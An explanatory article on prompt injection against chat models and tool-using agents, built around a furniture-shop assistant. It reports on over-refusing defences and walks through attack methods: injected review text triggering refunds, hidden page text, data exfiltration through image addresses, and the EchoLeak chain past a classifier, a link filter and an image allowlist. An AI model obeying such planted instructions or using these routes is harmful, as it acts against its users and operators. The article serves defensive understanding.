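# Prompt injection in chat models and in agents, and why tools make general defences harder

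## What is prompt injection, and how does an agent differ from a chat model?

Prompt injection is text in a language model's input that makes the model depart from what its developer or user asked. The user may type that text, or it may be in a web page, review or email that the model reads during a task. It is a security problem for nearly everyone who builds software on a language model, because such software mixes the developer's instructions with text that other people wrote.

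A language model is a program that continues text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token using only its trained weights and the context, which is the whole sequence of tokens it reads before producing the next one. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the context and runs the model again, until the reply is complete.

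A chat product adds fairly little to this. The developer writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the software places at the start of the context. The user's messages and the model's replies follow in order, with markers showing which is which. When the user sends a second message, the software gives the model the earlier conversation again with the new message at the end.

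### Tools and the agent loop

A tool is a function outside the model, such as a search, a database query or a refund, that runs when the model writes a call to it. The developer lists each tool's name and parameters in the context, and the model writes a call in a fixed format when the task seems to need one. The model only produces text, so ordinary software recognises the call, runs the function and adds the result to the context. The model then continues from there. An agent is a language model that works in a loop like this, deciding on a step, calling a tool and reading the result until the task is done.

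*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the agent's loop into six steps. The agent receives the system prompt and the user's prompt, may fetch documents from a knowledge base, may reason in writing about what to do next, and then generates a tool call. The environment executes the call, the result is added to the context, and the loop repeats. The two prompts and the tool result all end up in the same context, but Wang and colleagues class the prompts as inputs that designers generally trust and the tool result as untrusted, since the agent does not fully control the environment that produced it.

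A furniture shop might put an assistant on its website that, at first, only answers questions. The assistant's context holds a system prompt, the shop's product descriptions, delivery terms and returns policy, and whatever the customer types. When a customer asks whether a table will fit through a narrow door, the model answers from the text the shop supplied.

In its second form the assistant is an agent with six tools.

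| Tool | What it does | Whose words can come back into the context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read reviews | Fetches the reviews of a product | Anyone who can post a review |
| Read customer email | Fetches messages from the shop's inbox | Anyone who knows the address |
| Look up order | Fetches items, price, address and status | The shop's, plus any delivery note the buyer typed |
| Issue refund | Pays money back | The payment software's |
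| Change address | Redirects a delivery | The order system's |
| Send email | Writes to any address | The mail software's |

Suppose a customer writes that a chair arrived with a cracked leg and that she has emailed a photograph. The model calls the order lookup and reads that she bought the chair. It calls the email tool and reads her message. It calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount, reads the confirmation, and uses the email tool again to tell her that the money is on its way. Each of these four tool calls adds text to the context that the model did not write.

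The last three tools in the table perform consequential actions, which are calls that change something or send information out. The first three only read, but two of them are there to bring in untrusted content, which is any text that someone other than the developer or the authorised user could have written. The order lookup can also bring in untrusted content through the delivery note.

### Direct and indirect injection, and jailbreaks

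In direct prompt injection, the user writes the injected text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer who asks a company's chatbot for a quote on a new car and tries to manipulate it into giving a large discount. Both forms of the shop assistant face this attack, since both have customers, and in both cases the shop is at risk.

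Indirect prompt injection arrives in third-party content. For example, someone posts a review of a bookcase that includes an instruction to any software reading it, about refunds or customer records. A customer later asks the shop's assistant what people think of the bookcase. She has done nothing wrong and may never see the review, but the assistant may follow the instruction and act against her or the shop.

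The line between the two is not always clear. A user can, in good faith, paste a passage from a web page into the chat without noticing that it contains an attacker's instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use one term for both. The distinction is still useful for the shop because it separates cases in which the user is the attacker from cases in which the user is a likely victim.

A jailbreak, unlike a prompt injection, targets the safety rules that a model's maker has trained into the model, such as a refusal to explain how to build a weapon. Willison (2024) objected that people kept confusing the two terms. His definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, limit prompt injection to attacks on applications that join untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes a jailbreak,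 which disguises a harmful request as a harmless one, from an injection, which disguises user input as a system instruction.

Usage is not settled. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard catalogues of threats, OWASP's Top 10 for language models and MITRE ATLAS, both file jailbreaking under prompt injection. The grouping has some logic, since both attacks work through crafted input, but it obscures the fact that protection against jailbreaks does not necessarily protect against injection. This matters to the shop because refunding £140 is a routine task for its assistant, not a dangerous one. A model that refuses every request about weapons may still issue that refund if a stranger's review contains an instruction to do so.

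### How the problem came to light, 2022 to 2023

The first report of prompt injection was private. According to Preamble's own account, *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company told OpenAI on 3 May 2022 that it could subvert classification tasks on a version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Preamble did not publish the account until 22 September. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, says Jon Cefalu made the report.

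By then the matter was public. Earlier that September Riley Goodside had posted examples on Twitter in which he asked GPT-3 to translate a passage, and the passage told the model to disregard the request and output something else. GPT-3 did so. It did so again when Goodside added a warning to his own instructions that the passage might contain a trick. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security exploit rather than a curiosity, since developers were already building products by gluing user input onto a prewritten prompt, and proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on database software. (A Twitter user had floated the same phrase in May, but Willison's post spread it.)

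In November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) measured two kinds of attack in *Ignore Previous Prompt*: goal hijacking, in which the model prints a string of the attacker's choice instead of doing its job, and prompt leaking, in which it reveals the developer's instructions. They used short handwritten inputs against 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page, and reached success rates of up to 58.6% for hijacking with a hostile target string and 23.6% for leaking. With a harmless target string, hijacking rose to 70%, which fits the point about refunds. The most capable GPT-3 version they tried was also the easiest to hijack, at 58.6% against 13.8% for the smallest. These models are four years old and the figures have only historical interest, but the method of counting successes across a fixed set of applications is still used.

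All of this work assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption and introduced the term indirect prompt injection. Applications had begun to fetch web pages, emails and documents on the user's behalf, so an attacker could plant instructions where a model was likely to retrieve them, without touching the application. They demonstrated this on Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser and followed instructions there that the user could not see. They also demonstrated it on code-completion tools and on test applications that they built around GPT-4. These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it would work. They also described, as a prospect, an email assistant that reads a planted message, looks up private data and sends it out, which the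 second form of the shop assistant has all the tools to do.

### A formal description

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, gave the attack a compact notation. Let *f* be the model and let ⊕ mean joining two strings end to end. The application has a target task, which consists of an instruction sᵗ and some data xᵗ. Normally the model receives the two joined together, and the application returns

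f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ).

The attacker has a task too, the injected task, with its own instruction sᵉ and its own data xᵉ. An attack is a function *A* that takes the target data and the injected task and produces compromised data:

x̃ = A(xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ).

The application then returns f(sᵗ ⊕ x̃), and the attack succeeds if this output accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task. For the shop, sᵗ might be an instruction to summarise the reviews of a bookcase, and xᵗ would be the honest reviews. The attacker's sᵉ might be an instruction to recommend a product, and xᵉ might be the name of a rival's bookcase.

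In this threat model, the attacker can alter the data but not the instruction sᵗ or the model *f*. In the experiments, the attacker also does not know sᵗ. The simplest version of *A* appends the injected task to the data, so that x̃ = xᵗ ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ. Other versions insert text between the data and the injected task, such as a fake answer that makes the original task look finished.

Liu and colleagues used seven ordinary language tasks, including spam detection and summarisation, and tested all 49 pairings of target and injected task. On GPT-4, plain appending scored 0.62 on average and the forged answer 0.70. These scores measure how well the model performed the injected task, by accuracy or by similarity to a reference text, so a model that is poor at the task scores low even when it follows the injected instruction completely. The researchers therefore also compared the output under attack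 with the same model's output when asked directly to do the injected task. Averaged over ten models, their strongest attack scored 0.62 on the first measure and 0.78 on the second.

The definition fits an application that processes one block of data and returns one answer, but it must be broadened slightly for an agent. An agent's context grows at every turn. If cₖ is the context at step *k*, the next one is cₖ₊₁ = cₖ ⊕ (tool call) ⊕ (tool result). An attacker who controls any one result can therefore place an injected task that stays in every later context unless the software removes it. The words "instead of" in the definition are also too narrow, because an attacker who wants customer records would prefer the assistant to finish the legitimate task as well, so that nobody notices.

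### Attack success rate and utility

Tests of defences often use two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes, with or without an attack present. Tests have to report both, because a shop assistant could reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request, or keep all its utility by having no defence. Over-defence is the loss of utility that occurs when a defence blocks legitimate instructions or actions, such as refunds for honest customers. Wang and colleagues found defences that refused so early that the agent became unusable for complex tasks.

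A small error rate can be misleading when injections are rare. If the shop receives 10,000 emails in a month, 20 of which contain an injection, a detector might catch all 20 and wrongly flag 1% of the honest ones. It would then stop about 100 honest emails, and about five out of six of its alarms would be false.

The attack success rate is also easy to misread, because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The rate also applies only to the attacks tested, and an adaptive attack, one designed against the particular defence, may succeed far more often than a standard one.

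Evaluations should measure utility both with and without attacks. A defence that abandons the task whenever it detects an injection may keep the attack success rate at zero and appear not to reduce utility on clean data. But anyone could then stop the shop's assistant from discussing a bookcase just by posting a review that triggers the detector.

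## Why is the underlying problem the same in a chat model and an agent?

A language model predicts the next token from everything in its context, whether it runs in a chat window or inside an agent. Nothing in that computation enforces a distinction between tokens that may give instructions and tokens that may only supply information. An instruction hidden in a product review can therefore affect the output in either setting. The two settings differ in how the surrounding software uses that output.

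### One sequence of tokens

The software that builds the context can identify the source of each piece of text. It joins the system prompt, the customer's message, any retrieved page and any tool result into one sequence, with markers around each piece to indicate its role.

These markers are also tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces them to a formatting trick. Early models tended to continue a question with another question, so people typed labels such as "User" and "Assistant" to get an answer. Developers later replaced the typed labels with reserved markers that only the software inserts. Outsiders now find it hard to forge a marker, but the model still has to learn from training examples how to treat text differently depending on its marker.

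The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In a standard model, the word "refund" gets the same embedding whether the shop or a reviewer wrote it. The model then passes the embeddings through many layers. In each layer it updates the numbers at every position with a weighted sum of information from the positions it can see, an operation called attention. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split this sum by source. For a position *c* that affects what the model does next, the sum is

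Σ αⱼvⱼ (over trusted positions *j*) + Σ αⱼvⱼ (over untrusted positions *j*),

where vⱼ is the information from position *j* and αⱼ is the weight it receives. Training can make the weights on a reviewer's words small, or teach the model to use those words only as information. But the next token depends on the total, and a standard model has no rule that sets the second sum to zero. Such a rule would also make the assistant useless for some of its work, since it has to read the reviews in order to summarise them.

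### One injected request in both forms of the assistant

Suppose a man buys a bookcase for £140 and reviews it. Halfway through the review, he addresses any AI assistant that may be reading. He claims that the shop has recalled the bookcase, gives his order number and tells the assistant to refund the order.

The first form of the assistant cannot fetch reviews, but a customer can copy this one into the chat and ask whether the bookcase is any good. The model computes its next token from the system prompt, the shop's product texts, her question and the review. The reviewer's sentences make the model more likely to reply that the shop has recalled the bookcase and is refunding buyers. If it does, this false claim may lose the shop a sale, but no money is transferred.

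In the second form, the customer asks the same question without pasting anything. The model writes a call to the review tool, and the software adds the reviews to the context. The model again computes its next token from everything in its context. The same sentences now raise the probability of a refund call with the reviewer's order number, because the context also lists a refund tool and the format for calling it. If the model writes that call, the software recognises it and pays out £140.

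The model performs the same step in both cases, although only the agent's context lists the tools. A chat model could write the same refund call if someone described the format to it, but the customer would only see an odd line of text on her screen. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, described the change similarly at a 2026 conference, saying that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer and can now start a chain of real actions.

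The same mistake can happen without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated an email client with a version of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. They told the model never to act on requests inside emails and asked it for a summary. In one email, a colleague planning a team event asked the recipient to confirm receipt, and the model wrote a call to send the confirmation.

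### The confused deputy

In computer security, a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf has long been called a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file for the compiler's debugging notes. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file of its own, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to the company's system directory.

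That directory also held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write his debugging notes to that file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy concluded that the compiler was acting on authority from two parties and had no way to keep the two apart. Checking for forbidden file names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and would hold more in future. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his own output file. Since he had none for the billing file, he could not direct the compiler to it.

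The shop's agent resembles the compiler. It has the shop's authority to pay refunds, and the reviewer, who doesn't, gets the agent to use it for him. Hardy's remedy was possible in the compiler because its programmers knew which lines of code wrote statistics for the company and which wrote notes for the customer, so they could attach the right authority to each. A language model has no such separation. The same weights produce a refund call whether the customer's words or the reviewer's prompted it, and the call contains no record of whose words did.

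### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Many programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the shop's website has a search box, and its programmer builds each database command by pasting the customer's words into a prewritten line of SQL. An attacker can type text that ends the search command early and adds another command. The database receives one string and runs all of it. Willison had this attack in mind when he named prompt injection.

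Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The programmer sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the customer's words separately. The database treats whatever goes in the blank as a value to search for, even if it looks like a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that comparing the two attacks misleads security staff into expecting a similar remedy. A database handles commands and values differently, so a parameterised query can keep them separate. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. The developer may put the system prompt and the customer's message in separate fields, which looks a little like a parameterised query, but the software joins the fields before the model processes them.

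David C therefore proposes to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but he thinks they may never be able to fix prompt injection completely, and that developers should make it less likely and limit the damage. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. He also fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

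The argument gives good reason to doubt that a model can be guaranteed to resist prompt injection, but it is weaker evidence of how often attacks will succeed, because a model with no built-in distinction between instructions and data can still learn one from training. Several groups have measured how well current models make this distinction.

### How well models separate instructions from data

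Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues built their test on a simple comparison. They took a task, some data and an unrelated question called a probe, and placed the probe either with the instructions, where the model should answer it, or in the data, where the model should only process it. One item asks for the sentiment of a paragraph about a failed product launch, and its probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has almost certainly answered the probe. The researchers call such a word a witness. The separation score is

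The ratio is the number of items where the witness appears only when the probe is in the instructions, divided by the number of items where it appears when the probe is in the instructions.

A score of 100% means that the model never answered a probe placed in the data if it could answer the same probe given as an instruction. The test set, SEP, has 9,160 items.

Nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% when the researchers put instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. GPT-4's score rose to 95.3% after the researchers chose a prompt that told it to treat the marked data only as data, though it still answered hundreds of probes. Further training raised the average score of the seven models they could retrain from 37.5% to 95.5%, but the share of probes the models answered when they were supposed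 to fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the test has weaknesses. Developers train models to do what the user's message asks, so answering a question there is not clearly a mistake. GPT-4 also helped to write the test items, which may have raised its later score. *SecOPD* (2026) adds that searching for witness words can overstate the failure, because a model may quote the probe without following it. The search can also understate the failure, because a model that refuses everything never produces a witness. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) guards against this by also checking that the model engaged with the task. In that paper, training a Llama 3.1 model to rank instructions by source cut the share of probes it followed in data about fivefold, to between 11.8% and 13.9%.

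A more recent experiment looked for the opposite confusion, in which a model takes the user's own words for data. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, gave 20 models 300 editing jobs. In each, the user asks for an edit, pastes a text and then types a casual remark underneath, such as a complaint about a bad night's sleep. The researchers counted how often the remark turned up in the edited text. Every model made the mistake, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. An extra blank line before the remark did not significantly help any of them. The results for three frontier models were:

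| Model | Remark on the next line | Markers around the pasted text | Markers and an instruction to leave out other text | No markers, and a remark that suits the pasted text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% |

As the last column shows, the models absorbed the remark about two or three times as often when it resembled the pasted text, such as a code comment typed below some code. A human editor might make the same mistake, since nothing in the message shows where the pasted text ends. The third column is encouraging for developers who can mark that boundary, but nobody in this experiment was trying to defeat the markers.

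### How models infer who is speaking

Ye and colleagues studied how models internally represent the source of a text. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in five different role markers: system, user, tool output, the model's reply and the model's private reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal numbers which marker surrounded a token. Since the passages were the same under every marker, the classifier could only learn the effect of the markers.

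The researchers next applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, it assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation inside user markers. The style of the text had the same internal effect as the marker and outweighed a marker that contradicted it.

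They repeated the test on four models with 200 real conversations, this time placing users' messages inside tool markers. In an indirect injection, text that sounds like a user likewise arrives in a tool result. The classifier still gave the messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than 20% of being tool output.

This internal confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file while it summarised a web page, the request stayed the same and only the text around it varied. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the request registered least as user text and 70% in the group where it registered most. In a separate chat experiment, with text that imitated the model's own reasoning, success rose from 9% to 90% in the same way. The pattern supports Ye and colleagues' claim that one mechanism is behind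 both kinds of attack.

This evidence is limited because the four models are of moderate size, from 20 to 120 billion parameters, and this kind of classifier finds only simple patterns. Confusion also doesn't mean that every injection works. In another of their agent tests, all but one of the models obeyed a plain injected command in at most 2% of trials. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the models memorising familiar attacks, which would leave them exposed to unfamiliar ones.

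### Could a new architecture restore the separation?

Pant and colleagues argue that no model of the current type can separate the two perfectly. Suppose an observer sees the model's internal numbers for one token and has to guess whether the token came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of internal numbers are. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best observer would be wrong 1% of the time.

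Overlap is certain for the initial embeddings, because shops and reviewers use many of the same words. In the deeper layers, where the surrounding text has changed the numbers, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap rather than prove it. Their theorem also does not establish how often an attack would succeed, so a model that failed once in a billion attempts would still satisfy it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument: if a model learns to recognise instructions from their content, an attacker who controls the content can in principle imitate them.

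Neither argument rules out designs in which a token's source does not depend on its content. Pant and colleagues exempt models that process trusted and untrusted text through separate channels, models that block attention from untrusted text to the parts that select actions, and systems in which software outside the model approves each tool call.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds a partial separation between instructions and data into the model. An instruction token keeps its usual embedding, and a data token gets the same embedding rotated by 90 degrees. The software chooses between them based on where the text came from, so a reviewer cannot change the choice by writing differently. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks.

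Separation scores on SEP were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those of the same models trained with markers and an explanatory prompt, with little loss of utility in most cases. On one standard set of indirect injections, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, and on another from 45.6% to 28.1%. When the researchers gave the injected words the instruction embedding instead, the model followed them almost twice as often, which shows that the rotation caused at least part of the gain.

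A classifier could tell instructions from data perfectly at the first layer of an ASIDE model, yet the model still followed some of the instructions in the data. A correct label is therefore not enough, because the model must also learn to act on it in every case. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies this as the main difficulty for all such designs, since the labels may turn out to have no effect on what the model does. The ASIDE tests used single exchanges with models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, so they do not show how the method would perform over an agent's many steps.

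Even a perfect separation would still allow some attacks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can corrupt the details of a tool call even when the model follows no foreign instruction. If the shop asks its agent to update an order with the address in the customer's latest email, and someone has forged that email, the agent will do what the shop asked and send the furniture to the wrong house. A parameterised query has the same limit, since the database will still store a false address.

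### How far the sameness goes

Although the mechanism is the same, agents are riskier than chat models and harder to protect. A customer can ignore a strange answer in a chat window, but an agent's software may carry out a tool call before anyone has seen it. Agents also take more steps, so an instruction in the third of thirty emails can still affect how the agent handles the last one. Long chats have this problem too, but people usually read each reply before they continue.

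Memory extends the problem beyond a single task. Some agents save notes for later sessions, and Pant and colleagues include saving a note among the decisions that injected text can influence. If the shop's agent recorded the false recall as a fact about the bookcase, it might repeat it to customers weeks later, after the shop had deleted the review. If the note did not include its source, it would look like the agent's own knowledge. Researchers have begun to study this separately. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites work from this year on poisoned memories and on attacks that exploit how an agent's context is compressed. A chat product that remembers past conversations could have the same weakness, so the cause is the stored text, not the tools.

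The likely attacker also differs. The person attacking a chatbot is often its user, while an agent that reads reviews and email is also exposed to strangers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues deliberately use one term for both cases. The term suits the shared mechanism but is less helpful for choosing a defence, as one of their own designs shows. In that design, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any third-party data, so a review cannot add a refund to the list. They note that this does not protect against an injection in the user's own prompt, which the agent reads before it makes the list.

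The ASIDE results show a similar gap. The method cut the success rate of one set of indirect attacks by two thirds. It lowered the rate for two sets of direct attacks by only about nine percentage points, and did not lower it for a third set of direct attacks. A likely reason is that the shop's assistant should never follow instructions in a review, but it cannot treat customers' messages purely as data because the shop wants it to do much of what they ask.

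Permission checks also give much less protection against a stranger's instruction than against a user who asks for too much. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term "confused deputy" for an agent that does something its own user has no right to do, such as showing an employee everyone's salaries. A company can prevent this by limiting the agent to the permissions of the person it is serving. But as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains, an agent that follows a stranger's instruction acts with the permissions of an innocent user. A customer of the furniture shop, for example, has the right to change the delivery address of her own order. If the agent reads a review containing an instruction to redirect that order while it is serving her, a check on her permissions will allow the change.

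## What do tools add to the problem?

Tools add more places where strangers can put text into a language model's context, more actions that the model's output can trigger, and chains in which the result of one tool call influences the next. They do not change how the model reads its context.

### More places for text to enter

The agent's tools let it read reviews, emails and delivery notes that strangers may have written, and a review posted in March can still affect a conversation in June.

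An employee who looks at the same material may notice nothing. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) lists common ways to hide an instruction from someone viewing a web page in a browser, such as shrinking the text to a single pixel, making it almost transparent, or placing it in the page's metadata or source-code comments. An agent that reads the page's underlying text may still take in the hidden instruction.

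Text can also enter before the agent has called any tool, because its context includes a description of each available tool. Developers who build their own tools write these descriptions themselves, but many now connect other people's tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Willison describes as a standard for making tools available to systems built on language models. The tool provider supplies a program called an MCP server, which gives the agent's software a list of tools with a description of each in ordinary language.

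Suppose the shop connects a delivery company's MCP server so that its agent can track parcels. The tracking tool's description should explain that the tool takes a parcel number and returns a location. If the description also contained an instruction about refunds, the model would read that instruction in every conversation, even when nobody asked about a parcel. The tool might still return correct locations every time, so checking its results would not reveal the instruction.

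Goedecke, who writes about software engineering, compares connecting an MCP server to adding a third-party library. At worst, he argues, each function in the library passes requests to its maker's server, so the developer cannot inspect the code and the maker can change it at any moment. Tool descriptions can change too. The shop might approve the tracking tool on Monday and, unless its software compares the descriptions, have a different one in its agent's context on Tuesday.

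### More consequential actions

The security company Forcepoint, quoted by Help Net Security, says the impact of an attack depends on the agent's privileges. It considers an agent that can only summarise pages low-risk, and one that can send emails, run commands or make payments a high-impact target.

The systems that carry out these actions often check only who sent the request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. The shop's payment software, for example, can confirm only that a refund request came from the shop's agent.

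The actions also differ in how easily the shop can undo them. It can correct a delivery address until the van leaves, and it may be able to recover a refund, but it cannot take back an email containing a customer's details.

### Chains of calls

Suppose a review asks any AI assistant reading it to find a certain customer's order and send the details to an address given in the review. The agent reads the review, looks up the order and writes the email, taking the recipient from the first tool's result and the contents from the second's. None of these calls is unusual for this agent, so someone who examined them one at a time might well approve each of them.

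*Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) describes a longer attack chain that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated in Antigravity, Google's programming environment. A web page containing an integration guide led the model to collect code and passwords or similar credentials from the user's workspace. The model then used a browser subagent, a second agent working under the first, to send them to a malicious site. The page could not reach the workspace, but it could steer an agent that had access to both the workspace and a browser.

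### Why risk belongs to combinations of tools

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together allow an attacker to steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker places an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent follows it by sending the private data out through the external channel. If any of the three is missing, the attacker cannot complete the theft.

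The external channel is the easiest part of the trifecta to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, because the requested address can carry data. Loading an image or showing the user a link to click is enough. He lists 14 products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025, in which researchers had found this kind of flaw. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outward channel. People who combine tools from several makers have no single vendor to fix the flaw for them, and Willison criticises MCP for encouraging such combinations. A single connector can also provide the whole trifecta. GitHub's MCP server could read private code repositories and public issues, which anyone can file. It could also create pull requests, which are proposed code changes that an attacker could then read.

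The trifecta covers only the theft of data, so it leaves out the false refund. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it holds, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

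If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check should approve its actions. This rule is modelled on one for programmers of Chromium, the project behind Google's browser. The Chromium rule, which Willison (2025) quotes from *Chromium Docs*, allows at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

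The shop's six tools have these properties:

| Tool | [A] Untrustworthy inputs | [B] Sensitive system or private data | [C] Changes state or communicates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read reviews | Yes | No | No |
| Read customer email | Yes | Yes | No |
| Look up order | Yes, through delivery notes | Yes | No |
| Issue refund | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change address | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send email | No | Arguable | Yes |

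No single tool has all three properties, but eight of the fifteen possible pairs do, if the last tool counts as a "no" under [B]. Only two pairs complete the lethal trifecta: sending email with reading email, and sending email with looking up orders. The shop therefore has to judge each tool together with the assistant's other tools. Adding a refund tool to an assistant that answers only from the shop's own texts is a different decision from adding it to one that reads reviews. Each new tool also increases the number of combinations that need rules.

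Meta illustrates the choices with an email assistant that reads the inbox, summarises new messages and sends replies. Its developer can remove [A] by admitting only messages from trusted senders, remove [B] by running it in a test environment without real data, or restrict [C] by having a person approve each draft. These restrictions make the assistant less useful, and a shop would have little use for one that ignores unknown senders. An agent can also change its configuration during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then gaining access to internal systems, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate. Later designs build on this idea of breaking the path from source to action.

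### Can two properties be enough for an attack?

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that untrusted input and the ability to change state can cause harm without any private data. He did not demonstrate an attack, but a shop agent with only the review and email tools might follow a review that told it to announce a false recall. The announcement would come from the shop's own address.

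Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes access to any sensitive system. An agent without [B] can act freely only because it can't reach anything that matters much to its user's security, as in an isolated test environment. On Ayzenberg's reading, the shop's mail account is a sensitive system, so the agent in this example breaks the rule after all. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

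The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule stricter than its name suggests. Almost any action that matters involves a sensitive system, so an agent with [C] will usually have [B] as well. In practice, an agent that reads strangers' text needs supervision before it does anything important. This is sensible advice, but it rules out much of the unattended work people want agents for.

The other pairs also leave some risk. An assistant with [A] and [B] can falsely tell customers that a bookcase has been recalled, and Meta says the rule does not prevent this kind of misinformation. An assistant with [B] and [C] relies on trusted sources, but an attacker could take over one of them, such as a colleague's mailbox. Meta also notes that a person may approve a warning without reading it. A new session gives a clean start only if the agent does not carry over notes it made from untrusted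 text.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions in a chat window. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls it a "RAG-based chatbot". In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches for documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the context before the model answers. Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats, as well as internal websites. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send an email on its own. An employee could easily have mistaken it for a chat model with detailed knowledge of the company.

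Ravia's team at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could extract data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. The attack had four stages.

| Stage | What happened | Safeguard | Why the safeguard failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | The outsider's email reached the mailbox | A classifier that looked for prompt injections | The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
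| Retrieval | The employee asked Copilot a work question, and the search added the email to the context | None that kept outside text apart from internal data | |
| Collection | The model followed the email and put sensitive details from the context into the address of an image in its answer | A filter that removed external links | The filter missed a less common way of writing them |
| Exit | The employee's browser loaded the image automatically | A list of sites from which the page could load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request |

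The request for the image carried the details to the attacker's server. The employee did not have to open the email or click anything. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it in the answer, so she saw at most what looked like a broken image.

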